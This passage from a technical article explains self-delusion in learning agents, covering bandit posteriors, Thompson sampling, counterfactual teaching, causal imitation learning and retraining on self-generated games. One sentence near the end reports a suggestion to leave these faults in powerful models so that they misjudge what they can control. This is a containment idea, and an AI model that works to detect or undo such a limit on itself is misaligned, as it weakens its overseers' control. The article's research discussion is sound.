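each rescaled so that the probabilities of the arms add up to 1. The factors P(a | θ) are the expert's rule. The two learners choose their next pull in the same way, by mixing the expert's behaviours according to the posterior, so these factors account for the whole difference between them. The second formula is the one for interventions, P(θ | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂, …).

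It is also what ordinary conditioning gives, if the model is right about who acted. Let π be the learner's own rule for choosing. The true probability of the learner's history together with θ is

P(θ) × π(a₁) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, o₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₂) × …

The rule π can depend on the history but not directly on θ, so its factors cancel, as the random draw did in the two-box game, leaving the on-policy posterior.

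So Bayes' rule still applies here, and the do-operator corrects a model in which the factor for the action describes somebody else's behaviour. Ortega and Braun similarly show that intervening on a variable is the same as conditioning in an altered model, where the variable is certain to take the value it was set to, whatever θ is. Because that value is certain under every hypothesis, observing it can't favour any of them.

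The cancellation works for any π, even a deluded one, as long as the history was its only input. Someone who finds the record of nineteen pulls of arm 3 can therefore work out the correct posterior from it, even though the learner that produced the record could not.

The equivalence also covers games with more than one player. Swamy and colleagues describe the off-policy model as one in which the expert makes every move up to the present and then hands over control. Suppose the expert plays the first two rounds, pulling arm 3 both times and getting nothing. The probability of arm 3 is now correctly 50 percent, because an informed player chose it twice. The learner then takes over, pulls arm 3 and also gets nothing. A model that places the hand-over correctly includes the factors for the first two pulls but not the third, and the probability falls to 25 percent. The off-policy model includes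 all three, and the probability rises to 67 percent.

### The Bayesian control rule

The on-policy learner is an instance of the Bayesian control rule, which Ortega and Braun proposed for mixing controllers when the environment is unknown. For each possible environment m, the designer supplies a prediction of what the environment will do, P(o | m, past), and a specialist controller that chooses actions according to P(a | m, past). The aim is a single controller that behaves as much as possible like the specialist for the actual environment.

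Ortega and Braun measure the distance between two controllers by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to record what one of them does with a code designed for the other. For a given past, the controller's expected distance from the right specialist is

Σ P(m | past) × Σ P(a | m, past) × log [P(a | m, past) / C(a | past)]

where C is the controller to find, the first sum runs over environments and the second over actions. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. The first contains only the specialists, so the designer can't affect it. The second is

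−Σ P(a | past) × log C(a | past)

where P(a | past) is the average of the specialists' rules, weighted by P(m | past). A sum of this form is smallest when the two distributions are equal. The best controller therefore chooses each action with the probability that the weighted average of the specialists gives it. This holds for every past separately, so it doesn't matter how often each past occurs.

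Everything now depends on the weights P(m | past). If the designer treats past actions as evidence, the weights include the specialists' probabilities for those actions, and the controller is the one that latches. If the designer treats them as interventions, the result is the Bayesian control rule:

P(next a | do(past a), past o) = Σ P(next a | m, past) × P(m | do(past a), past o)

The weights come from a recursion, which takes one step after each new observation:

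new weight of m ∝ P(latest o | m, past, latest a) × old weight of m

A new action by itself changes nothing. Ortega and colleagues extend the recursion to hidden facts that change during the game by adding a factor for the probability of each new hidden fact given what came before.

The fourth run in the table of sample runs shows the recursion at work. After five rounds the learner gave its highest probability, 49 percent, to arm 3, which had paid out on its only pull. A learner that conditioned on its pulls could easily have locked onto arm 3. This one kept sampling, and over the next four rounds it got a payout and a blank from arm 1 and a blank each from arms 5 and 3. That left arms 1, 2 and 3 level at 29 percent each. Nine of the remaining eleven pulls paid out, all on arm 1, and the probability of arm 1 ended above 99.9 percent.

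### Thompson sampling

The mixture in the control rule can be hard to compute when the list of environments is long or infinite. But a program can draw from the mixture without computing it, by drawing one environment m according to the current weights and then drawing an action from the specialist for m. Each action has the same probability as it would under the full mixture.

This two-step procedure is Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. It draws one hypothesis from the current posterior and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. People had long used it because it was simple and worked well, but Ortega and colleagues stress that here it follows from the derivation and is not a rule of thumb. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) also applies it to several interacting adaptive agents and to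 agents that learn causal relationships by acting.

Sampling alone doesn't protect against delusion, because the latching controller can also sample a specialist from its weights. Only the posterior differs. With the correct posterior, sampling produces exploration without a curiosity bonus. An agent that gives an arm a 30 percent chance of being the best tries it about 30 percent of the time, and stops trying it as evidence against it accumulates.

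Ortega and Braun tested the rule on ten-armed bandits, drawing each arm's payout probability at random between 0 and 1. The specialist for each bandit always pulls its best arm. The learner keeps a distribution over each arm's payout probability, draws a value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Over 1,000 games of 1,000 rounds, they compared the learner with two other methods. A greedy method pulls the arm that looks best and occasionally a random one. The other method uses Gittins indices, which are scores computed in advance that include the value of the information a pull will bring.

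The greedy method's rate of pulling the best arm levelled off at about 60 percent. The Bayesian control rule and the Gittins method eventually performed about equally well, but the Gittins method did better early on because it chooses arms partly for the information they provide, while the control rule gains information through its random draws. Computing the Gittins scores took several hours, but the control rule needed no preparation.

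They did not run the latching controller on this test, but its behaviour is easy to work out. The specialists are perfect, so p/q is infinite. After a random first pull, the controller would rule out every bandit in which another arm is best and pull the same arm for all 1,000 rounds. On average it would get a payout in half of them, whereas the best of ten such arms pays out about 91 percent of the time.

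### What convergence requires

*Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) shows that the rule does not always end up behaving like the right specialist, and gives two conditions under which it does, for a finite list of environments.

Their proof keeps a running total for each wrong hypothesis. After every observation, it divides the probability the true hypothesis gave that observation by the probability the wrong one gave it, and adds the logarithm of the result to the total. If the total grows without limit, the probability of the wrong hypothesis goes to zero. But the growth depends on what the agent does. In the five-armed bandit, pulling arm 5 provides no evidence about whether arm 2 or arm 4 is better.

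The first condition, boundedness, requires the total over any set of rounds to stay within some fixed distance of its expected value, with high probability. This prevents luck from overwhelming the trend. The five-armed bandit does not strictly meet this condition, because the random variation in the payouts adds up and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The learner still converges because it pulls every arm at least 10 percent of the time. The total for each wrong arm therefore grows by at least 0.11 nats per round on average, and over a long game this trend outgrows the random variation. So the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

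The second condition, consistency, concerns hypotheses that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose two hypotheses agree about arms 1 and 2 but disagree about arm 3, and that the specialist for the first always pulls arm 1 while the specialist for the second always pulls arm 2. Neither pulls arm 3, so the agent never finds out which hypothesis is true and may divide its pulls between the first two arms forever. Consistency rules this out by requiring that if a hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one for every action the true hypothesis's specialist takes, the two specialists must act alike. Ortega and Braun compare this with the sure-thing principle in decision theory, under which a choice should not depend on differences between hypotheses that have no bearing on it. Designers who build every specialist to the same standard would normally satisfy this condition.

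Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, call the two assumptions "arguably quite strong" and do without them. They treat Thompson sampling and the Bayesian control rule as the same method, but their agent keeps each sampled environment for a whole planning horizon before sampling again. The horizon is long enough to cover most of the weight the agent gives to future rewards. They prove that the average gap between the agent's expected future reward and that of the best policy shrinks to zero in every environment on the list, even if the list is infinite. Their posterior contains only the probabilities of the observations, so it has no action factor that could cause a delusion.

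### Slow learning with a correct posterior

The change matters because of a weakness Ortega and Braun had pointed out themselves. For example, an agent might face one of two environments, each with two actions, A and B. In the first, it gets a reward only after choosing A k times in a row, and a single B sends it back to the start. The second is the same with A and B exchanged. An optimal planner picks one action and repeats it k times. By then it has either received the reward or learned that it is in the other environment.

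The Bayesian control rule starts with even odds, and no observation can change them until one action has come up k times in a row. Until then it draws a new environment at every step, which amounts to tossing a fair coin between A and B. Getting the same side k times in a row takes 2ᵏ − 1 tosses on average. That is 1,023 steps for k = 10, compared with 10 for the planner, and more than a million for k = 20.

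The rule's even odds are correct throughout, so it is not deluded here. It loses time because it makes a new draw at every step, which keeps interrupting the experiment that would have shown which environment it was in. A deluded agent would find out sooner. Its first A would make it certain of the first environment, so it would keep choosing A, and after k steps it would have either the reward or proof that it was wrong. With perfect specialists, though, that proof would leave it dividing zero by zero, as the frog did in the two-box game.

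Ortega and Braun suggest following one sampled specialist for several steps before drawing again, as Leike and colleagues' agent does, but they note that this can fail too. If the required run grows as 10 times the square root of the number of steps taken, an optimal planner that keeps to one action reaches the required length after 100 steps, but in most trials the Bayesian control rule never does.

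## Simulated runners: training with an expert who can be asked

The designers of the bandit learners gave them the expert's error rate and the payout rates, so the learners could treat a pull as an intervention by leaving one factor out of a formula. Few real models have this advantage. A neural network that learns from examples has no such factor to remove, so whether it learns the right probabilities depends on the examples, especially on who chose the actions in them.

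Swamy and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each episode has a random target speed, and the robot earns reward for staying close to it without wasting effort. The expert, a network trained on the task by reinforcement learning, receives the target speed as input, but the learner does not, at least at first.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant |
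|---|---|---|
| Range of target speeds | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.5 |
| What the learner can see | At every step, whether it is above or below the target | Nothing about the target until step 200, then the target itself |
| Expert's average total reward | 560 | 300 |

Swamy and colleagues compared two ways of training. Behavioral cloning fits a network to 25 recorded expert runs. DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced in 2010, starts from the same 25 runs, then lets the learner control the robot. For each state the learner reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there, and the network trains again on all the data collected so far. Swamy and colleagues repeated this nine times, adding 20 runs each time for HalfCheetah and 25 for Ant.

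One version of each method received only the current state, and the other also received a short history of the last five states and the four actions between them. The team trained every version four times and averaged its performance over 100 runs.

### More information, worse performance

Giving the cloned policy a history made it worse on both robots, even though the history contained useful information. In the recordings, the last few states show the robot's recent speed, which is about the target speed because the expert is in control. Recent speed is therefore an excellent clue to the target there, and for Ant it is the only clue during the first 200 steps. Once the cloned policy takes over, recent speed reflects only the policy's own earlier choices. If it happens to start slowly, it has reason to predict that the expert would keep running slowly, which is the latching seen in the bandit.

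Adding a history caused no such drop for DAgger. The DAgger learner with a history eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the one without, in the states it reached itself, but its total reward did not clearly improve. One likely reason is that a HalfCheetah without memory can already do fairly well by speeding up when it is below the target and slowing down when it is above.

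The two methods used about the same number of training steps but different data. On HalfCheetah, DAgger finished with 205 labelled runs and cloning with 25, so some of DAgger's lead may come from having more examples. That can't explain why a history hurt the cloned policy, since the versions with and without it were trained on the same 25 runs.

Swamy and colleagues also proved a general result about long episodes. A learner that trains on its own histories can come to match the expert's average reward if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the expert could always recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss of reward. Their guarantee for off-policy training adds up the errors from every step, so early mistakes can count for the rest of the episode.

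Their example is a walker on a cliff edge who steps off with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. The walker's error rate shrinks towards zero, but even with nothing hidden, the chance of still being on the cliff after 1,000 steps is only 1 in 1,001. The guarantee requires that mistakes can be undone because an expert's advice can't help a walker who has already fallen.

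### Counterfactual teaching

DAgger was not designed with hidden facts in mind. Ortega and colleagues worked out a training procedure that was, and they call its main ingredient counterfactual teaching. It needs a simulated task, an expert who can answer questions during training, and a network with some memory of the game so far. In the five-armed bandit, one training game goes like this:

1. The program draws the best arm, θ. It shows θ to the expert but not to the model.
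2. The model gives a probability for each arm the expert might pull next.
3. The program draws an arm from those probabilities. This is the model's action, and it goes into the model's memory.
4. The expert, who knows θ, names the arm an expert would pull at this point. The model receives a penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to that arm.
5. The program discards the expert's answer. It affects neither the model's memory nor the game.
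6. The model forecasts whether its own pull will pay out. The game responds to that pull, and the model receives a penalty for the forecast in the same way.
7. The game continues from step 2 with the same θ.

After many games with different values of θ, the engineers fix the network's weights. From then on the model adapts to a new bandit only through its memory.

The penalty in step 4 is counterfactual because it concerns an action that the expert would have taken but that never happens. The model is penalised only for giving too little probability to the expert's arm, not for pulling a bad arm. The penalty in step 6 is factual because it compares a forecast with what happened. Ortega and colleagues note that the first penalty may be enough if the aim is only to act well, and that the second is a useful extra.

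Networks learn by gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would change the penalty. The gradient has to stop at the draw in step 3, so that later penalties don't affect how the model learns to choose earlier actions. Otherwise, training could reduce later penalties by steering games towards situations where the expert is easy to predict. Stopping the gradient treats the drawn action as a fixed input, so each prediction is trained only for its own accuracy.

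### Why this gives the interventional probabilities

We can see why the procedure works by comparing 10,000 training games in which the model pulls arm 3 first with 10,000 recorded games in which the expert pulled it first. As before, the expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent of the time. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent.

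| | The model pulled arm 3 | The expert pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games that begin with arm 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Arm 3 is the best arm in | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Games where the pull paid nothing | 6,500 | 4,500 |
| Arm 3 is the best arm in | 500 | 1,500 |
| Games where the expert then chooses arm 3 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Share of the games where the pull paid nothing | 14% | 27% |

The model chose without knowing θ, so arm 3 is the best arm in only a fifth of its games. The expert's choice depended on θ, so the proportion in the expert's games is three fifths.

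Under the standard score, a predictor does best when its probabilities equal the actual frequencies. Counterfactual teaching therefore pushes the network towards 14 percent after the input "arm 3, no payout", while training on the recordings pushes it towards 27 percent after the same input. The intervening and conditioning learners, respectively, computed these probabilities in the last section.

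The proof by Ortega and colleagues generalises this count. The factors for the model's own rule, π, cancel as they did in the bandit. The expert's answers also have probabilities, but nothing later depends on them because the program discards them, so they sum to 1 and drop out. Among all training games with a given history, the share belonging to each θ is therefore P(θ | do(past actions), past observations). The expert's next answer, averaged over those games, has the probability

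P(expert's next action | do(past actions), past observations)

The penalty is smallest when the model's prediction equals this number, and the same argument applies to its forecasts of the payouts. The causal information is in the training procedure, which lets the model's draws affect the game and keeps θ from affecting the draws. The network itself contains no causal graph or do-operator. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the right answer and is trained long enough to find it.

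The result holds only for the kind of history that occurs in training, where the model takes every action. Suppose that after training, an expert plays the first two rounds, pulls arm 3 both times and gets nothing, and then hands over to the model. As the last section showed, arm 3 should have a 50 percent chance of being the best. The trained model treats the two pulls as its own and gives arm 3 a 2.7 percent chance.

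Ortega and colleagues therefore recommend treating an item and its intervened version as two different symbols. With three items that can each take two values, there are 8 possible histories. If each item can also come from either the model or outside, there are 64, and training has to cover them all.

### How this differs from DAgger

DAgger and counterfactual teaching look almost the same in practice, since both ask an expert what to do in situations the learner brought about, but they were meant to solve different problems. DAgger deals with drift. If the learner could predict the expert's actions exactly, there would be little drift, and asking the expert would bring little benefit over plain copying. Counterfactual teaching deals with cases where θ is hidden, and Ortega and colleagues argue that the expert's answers are then necessary however large the network is and however many recordings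 it has seen.

Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching, with the same scoring rule, is equivalent to the FORWARD algorithm, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. FORWARD trains a separate policy for each time step, in order. The policy for the third step, for example, learns from the expert's answers in situations that the first two policies produced. Such a policy is never trained on a history that the expert chose, so it cannot learn that past actions reveal θ.

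DAgger is less strict about this, because its data still include the original expert runs. The runs by earlier versions of the learner do no harm, because those versions didn't know θ either, so their rules cancel too. But the 25 expert runs on HalfCheetah train the network to treat actions as evidence about θ, and nothing in the input marks those actions as the expert's.

To estimate the size of the effect in the bandit, suppose the data contained 25 expert games for every 180 by a learner that already plays correctly. After one failed pull of arm 3, the best prediction for this mixture would be a 15 percent chance that the expert chooses arm 3, close to the correct 14 percent. After five failed pulls of arm 3 in a row, it would be 22 percent, compared with a correct 10 percent. The error grows because long runs on one arm are typical of experts, so expert games make up a larger share of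 such histories.

### Learning from histories that others collected

The training histories don't have to come from the model, as long as whoever produced them didn't know θ. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to train the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (a transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models). For each training example, they drew a task, collected a history of actions and rewards from it by some procedure, such as choosing at random, and labelled the history with the best action for that task. The network learned to predict the label from the history.

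In the bandit tests, each of five arms had an average reward between 0 and 1, plus noise, and the histories had up to 500 pulls. The trained network then played new bandits, adding its own pulls and rewards to the history. It did about as well as Thompson sampling, although nothing in its training had rewarded exploration. In another test, an agent had to find a hidden goal in a dark room of 10 by 10 squares. The network was given a record of random wandering with an average total reward of 1.1, and it then earned 61.5.

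Lee and colleagues proved that, for bandits, a network that fits its training data perfectly is exactly a posterior sampler, the general form of Thompson sampling. Their proof requires that each action in a training history depend on the hidden task only through the earlier part of that history, a condition they call compliance. This is the same condition that makes π cancel. They also showed that compliant ways of collecting histories all lead to the same trained model if they can produce the same histories.

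In the five-armed bandit with the fallible expert, such a network would choose arm 3 with probability 8 percent after one failed pull. With counterfactual teaching, the probability is 14 percent because the network also copies the expert's mistakes.

In one experiment without compliance, Lee and colleagues trained a second network on histories into which they had mixed varying amounts of expert play, so that frequent pulls of an arm were evidence in its favour. On new recordings that also contained expert play, this network did better than the original, as expected. They do not report how it did when it collected its own history, but by the argument above, it would be prone to treat its own pulls as partly the expert's.

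Random histories rarely resemble those of a learner that has settled on an arm. With five arms and uniformly random pulls, the chance that the next nine pulls repeat the first is about 1 in 2 million. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each training history its own random pull frequencies, with extra weight on one randomly chosen arm. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) analysed the general case in *Transformers as Decision Makers* and found that a network trained this way learns the expert's average action given the history, with an error that grows as the expert's behaviour diverges from that of the procedure that collected the histories. Counterfactual teaching avoids much of this mismatch because the model trains on the histories it will later produce, but it needs a simulator and an expert during training.

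*Vintix II* (2026) scales the method up to several domains of control at once, and its model can work either from scratch or after a few demonstrations. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), Dong, He and colleagues replaced the rewards in the histories with comparisons, such as which of two actions was better. They also developed versions that don't need best-action labels, which are often hard to obtain. These models performed about as well as ones that had rewards.

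It is less clear whether the trained networks are posterior samplers. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested two properties that every posterior sampler must have. First, changing the order of the history in a simple bandit must not change the model's choices, because only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm matter. Second, a model's current probabilities must equal the average of its probabilities after futures that it simulates, because a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction.

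The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed every test of the first property. Two variants that also predict rewards, which is necessary for testing the second property, failed nearly all the tests of both properties. Some of these networks still earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues used 5,000 games or simulated futures per test, enough to detect small deviations, so the failures show systematic deviations but not necessarily large ones.

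However, the tests would not detect self-delusion. The latching learner from the bandit would pass both, because its beliefs depend only on the number of pulls and payouts for each arm, and its simulated futures contain the payouts it wrongly expects. Catching it would require comparing its forecasts with a real game.

### Why recordings alone are not enough

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider it unrealistic in many domains to assume that an expert can answer questions during training. In robotics, the expert is often a program in a simulator and is easy to query, but for a human driver or surgeon there may be only recordings.

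Ortega and colleagues explain what goes wrong with counterfactual teaching from recordings. Suppose a recorded game begins with the expert pulling arm 3. The program can easily compute the first penalty from the model's prediction and the expert's recorded choice. Then it draws the model's own action, which is arm 5. The recording contains the result of pulling arm 3, but not the result of pulling arm 5 or the expert's next choice in a game that began that way.

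Continuing with another recording that does begin with arm 5 would not solve the problem. The expert in that recording probably pulled arm 5 because it was the best, and the two recordings have the same best arm in only 15 percent of cases. Substituting recordings also brings the delusion back. The model would learn that a first pull of arm 5 gives a reward 55 percent of the time, as it does in the recordings, although a pull that the model draws at random gives one 35 percent of the time.

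More recordings don't help, since even a collection of every possible sequence would contain the same 55 percent. The two-box game is the clearest example of the problem, since no method that uses only the expert's notes can determine whether there was a stagehand.

Recordings can be enough if one knows more about how they were produced. Suppose an engineer knows that each recorded bandit game had a single best arm, which stayed the same and which the expert favoured. In a long enough recording, that arm will stand out in both pulls and payouts. The engineer can then estimate the payout rates and the expert's error rate, build a simulator, and train a model in it. This depends on knowledge about the best arm that the engineer could not have got from the recordings alone. Ortega and colleagues concluded in 2021 that some such hypotheses about the hidden variable, here the best arm, are necessary,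 and that nobody yet knew how to build them neatly into this kind of training.

### Assumptions that stand in for the expert

Recent work on imitation with hidden variables differs mainly in its assumptions. Some of it assumes a causal diagram drawn from knowledge of the task. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines causal imitation learning as learning a policy from recorded data and a causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues used such a diagram to choose the safe variables for their maze robots.

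Other methods use an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects one variable and affects a second only through the first. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a naive model may predict that raising prices sells more tickets. Fuel costs also change prices but don't affect how many people want to fly, so price changes caused by fuel costs reveal the real effect of price on sales.

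In imitation learning, past history can serve as the instrument. Shao and colleagues distinguish facts that only the expert sees, such as seasonal demand, from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees, such as shifting operating costs. They assume that the noise adds to the expert's intended action, and that noise from more than a certain number of steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The history up to that point is then also unrelated to the current noise, so the learner can use it to separate the expert's intentions from the noise.

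In a simulated ticket market and on three simulated robots, the method came closer to the expert than the alternatives did. In the ticket market, plain cloning did about as badly as random play, whether or not it used a history. The method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older histories carry less information about the present.

Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, dropped the assumption that we know how long the noise lasts. They devised a statistical test that finds a past state old enough to use as an instrument. The test works only under certain conditions. If all the relationships are linear, for example, some of the random variation must depart from a bell curve, because otherwise valid and invalid instruments look the same.

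These methods mostly deal with noise, and removing noise does not by itself remove self-delusion. Shao and colleagues train their learner to predict the expert's average intended action given the history, which includes the expert's past actions. This is the best possible prediction for the expert's own histories. In the five-armed bandit, which has no such noise, the prediction would be 27 percent after a failed pull of arm 3, and the learner would keep using that figure even when it had made the pull itself.

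## The padlock game: retraining a model on its own attempts

Engineers who have recordings but no expert to ask may still be able to let the model act and see what happens. Douglas and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They trained a network on expert games, let it play, and trained it again on its own games, labelled with their true results. Unlike counterfactual teaching, this method doesn't require anyone who knows the hidden fact.

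### Ten known switches and five unknown ones

The game is a padlock with 15 on–off switches, which opens when they all match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. Ten settings of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change at random from game to game. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they flip each wrong switch once and need at most 15 moves.

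Each record lists the starting positions, the switches the expert flipped and a symbol for "open", but never the code. A model can learn the ten fixed settings from these records, but the other five remain a latent variable. The expert flips one of those five only when it is wrong, whereas the model has to guess, so a switch the model flips is as likely to end up wrong as right. Because the expert's last flip always opened the lock, the model predicts that the lock is open once it has finished its own flips.

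Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer for 2,000 steps on the experts' games. Each game began with a symbol giving its result, which they set to "success" whenever the model was playing. They then had the model play, relabelled as failures all attempts that missed the code, and trained it on its attempts for another 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a fresh network for 4,000 steps on random flips.

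| Training | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random flips only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure compares the model's forecast that the lock is open with the true probability, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Retraining cut the measure to about an eighth of its earlier value but hardly changed how often the lock opened.

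### Why the forecast improved

Retraining corrects the forecast for the same reason counterfactual teaching does. The model chose its flips without knowing the code, so the results of its own games occur with the frequencies P(o | do(a)). Training on those games teaches the model these probabilities.

The method works only if the hidden fact varies independently of the model's choices and the recorded results are true. If the model had written the "open" symbol into the records itself, retraining would have confirmed its mistake. Ortega and colleagues warn that this can happen to language models that learn from their own text.

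### Why the success rate barely changed

The reported percentages correspond to 1,667 and 1,746 wins in 10,240 games. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

Douglas and colleagues expected retraining to help with opening the lock too, because a model that conditions on success should favour better strategies, such as trying more combinations. But a player that copies the experts flips each switch at most once. Its last five switches pass through at most six of their 32 possible settings, so it opens the lock in at most 6/32, or 18.8 percent, of games. Both rates are just below this limit, which suggests the retrained model still played like the experts.

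A better player would flip some switches back, which no expert ever does. A player who knew only the ten fixed settings could always open the lock eventually, because 31 single flips are enough to try all 32 settings of the other five switches. Douglas and colleagues do not say how many moves the model had, but even with a limit of 15, this player would succeed about 34 percent of the time.

The network trained without expert records did no better than blind play. Fifteen flips pass through at most 16 of the lock's 32,768 combinations, so blind play succeeds at most 0.049 percent of the time. The network's random training games contained almost no successes, so it could not learn the ten fixed settings from them. The model trained on expert records therefore learned most of what it needed from those records, even though they also caused its delusion.

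### What the delusion measure measures

The paper's formal definition of delusion does not match the quantity in its results. The paper defines delusion as the relative entropy between the action probabilities of an expert who sees the hidden fact and those of the model, which doesn't. In the two-box game, the expert gives the right box probability 1 and the model gives it 1/2, so the delusion would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But an agent that correctly treats its choice as an intervention also gives each box 1/2 and would get the same score. The formula measures how much the hidden fact would change the expert's actions, so it can't distinguish ignorance from delusion.

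For the padlock, Douglas and colleagues instead used the relative entropy between the predicted and true probabilities of the "open" signal, which is the better measure. In the two-box game, it is 0.69 for the deluded agent, which is certain of a prize that is there half the time, and 0 for the correct agent.

A model that is certain the lock is open scores 1.3863, the natural logarithm of 4, if the true probability is one quarter. The paper does not explain why it would be one quarter, and it describes the measurement in detail only for a smaller lock, with three fixed and three random switches. If this reading is right, the score of 0.1773 fits a forecast of about 53 percent, still about twice the true probability, or about 3 percent if retraining overshot.

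The experiment shows that a trained network can have the delusion, just as the exact Bayesian learners in the bandit problem can, and that ordinary training on the network's own results can shrink it. The game can't show how large the effect is elsewhere, because Douglas and colleagues built it to produce the delusion. Nothing in the model's input hints at the last five settings, and every attempt is judged promptly and correctly. In most practical tasks, the hidden facts leave some traces and the verdicts are less reliable.

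### The three-card game

The same paper describes a related fault, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. A model with this fault chooses its current move as if a less skilled player would make the later ones. This can happen even when there is no hidden fact about the world.

Their example is a game of three rounds, in each of which the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player picks afterwards. All other sequences lose. The training games come from players who pick at random, so a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, compared with half of those who open with a heart. If a model trained on these games conditions on winning, it opens with a diamond with probability

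(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The model therefore plays the safe heart two times in three, although the diamond is the better opening. In the winning games that open with a diamond, the next two cards are always diamonds, so the model would play them and win every time. The 1/4 chance of winning after a diamond is correct for the random players but not for the model.

Treating the first card as an intervention doesn't help. Nothing hidden influenced the random players' choices, so P(win | do(diamond)) is also 1/4. The mistake is to forecast the later cards as if a random player will choose them.

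Retraining does help. Suppose the model plays many games, and the engineers train it on the ones it won. It won every game that it opened with a diamond and half of those that it opened with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of the diamond:

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart | Games won | Incoherence at the first card (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 37.5% | 0.057 |
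| Model that conditions on winning | 1:2 | 66.7% | 0.059 |
| After one retraining | 1:1 | 75% | 0.057 |
| After two | 2:1 | 83.3% | 0.044 |
| After three | 4:1 | 90% | 0.028 |

The last column applies Douglas and colleagues' measure of incoherence to the opening card. The measure is the relative entropy between the player's choices after another round of conditioning on winning and its current choices. It rises slightly before it falls, so a model's measured incoherence can increase while the model is improving.

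### Retraining in the limit

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind approaches an optimal policy in any finite game where the player sees the full state and either wins or loses at the end. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every state.

The proof works backwards from the last move. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of winning and then rescales, so after k rounds the probability is proportional to its original value times the kth power of the win rate. The best action's probability approaches 1, or if several actions tie for best, they share it in their original proportions. Once the last move is close to optimal, the win rates for the move before it stabilize, and the same argument applies to each earlier move in turn.

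The theorem does not cover how long this takes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two arms that win 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. For a player who starts by picking at random, conditioning on winning raises the better arm's probability only from 50 to 50.5 percent, and the win rate from 50 to 50.005 percent. It takes 230 such rounds to make the better arm 99 percent likely. In the three-card game, the diamond reaches 99 percent after eight retrainings. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, so when the method fails to improve that rate, it is because the policy hardly changes.

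*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) extends the convergence result to a broad class of tasks, including ones with rewards along the way. Repeated retraining converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. For tasks with many steps, the paper's upper bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of the accuracy required, and the power can be very large. This fits the padlock game, where a model that had learned from experts would rarely have flipped a switch back and was retrained only once.

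### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues also tested incoherence in a trained network. They trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then conditioned it on victory and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 10,000 of its games, retrained it on them, and then repeated the process once. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and they averaged the scores over four repetitions of the experiment.

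| Model | Score when moving first | Score when moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on victory | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The model always moved first in the retraining games, so its gain when moving second came from what it had learned moving first. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily. When the model moved first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues had pointed out that their theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit.

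Some of the gain may have another cause. The training data contained every possible game once, so it gave them all equal weight. But if both players move at random, a particular five-move game is 24 times as likely as a particular nine-move game. The retraining games came from the real opponent, so they also corrected the model's forecasts of the opponent's moves.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might keep both faults in a powerful model so that it stays mistaken about what it can control or carry through. But further training on the model's own results would tend to undo this limit, and developers often train models this way to make them more useful.

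### Asking for a result

The models in these games were prompted for success and chose the actions that usually accompanied it. Decision Transformers, introduced in 2021, apply this idea to rewards of any size. Engineers train them on records of situations, actions and the total reward still to come. To use the model, they enter a high reward, and the model outputs the action it predicts would go with that reward.

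The difficulty is that good results depend on luck as well as good choices. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this using a gambling game with three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble has a 50% chance of paying 1, but it loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. The player whose games are recorded picks among the three at random.

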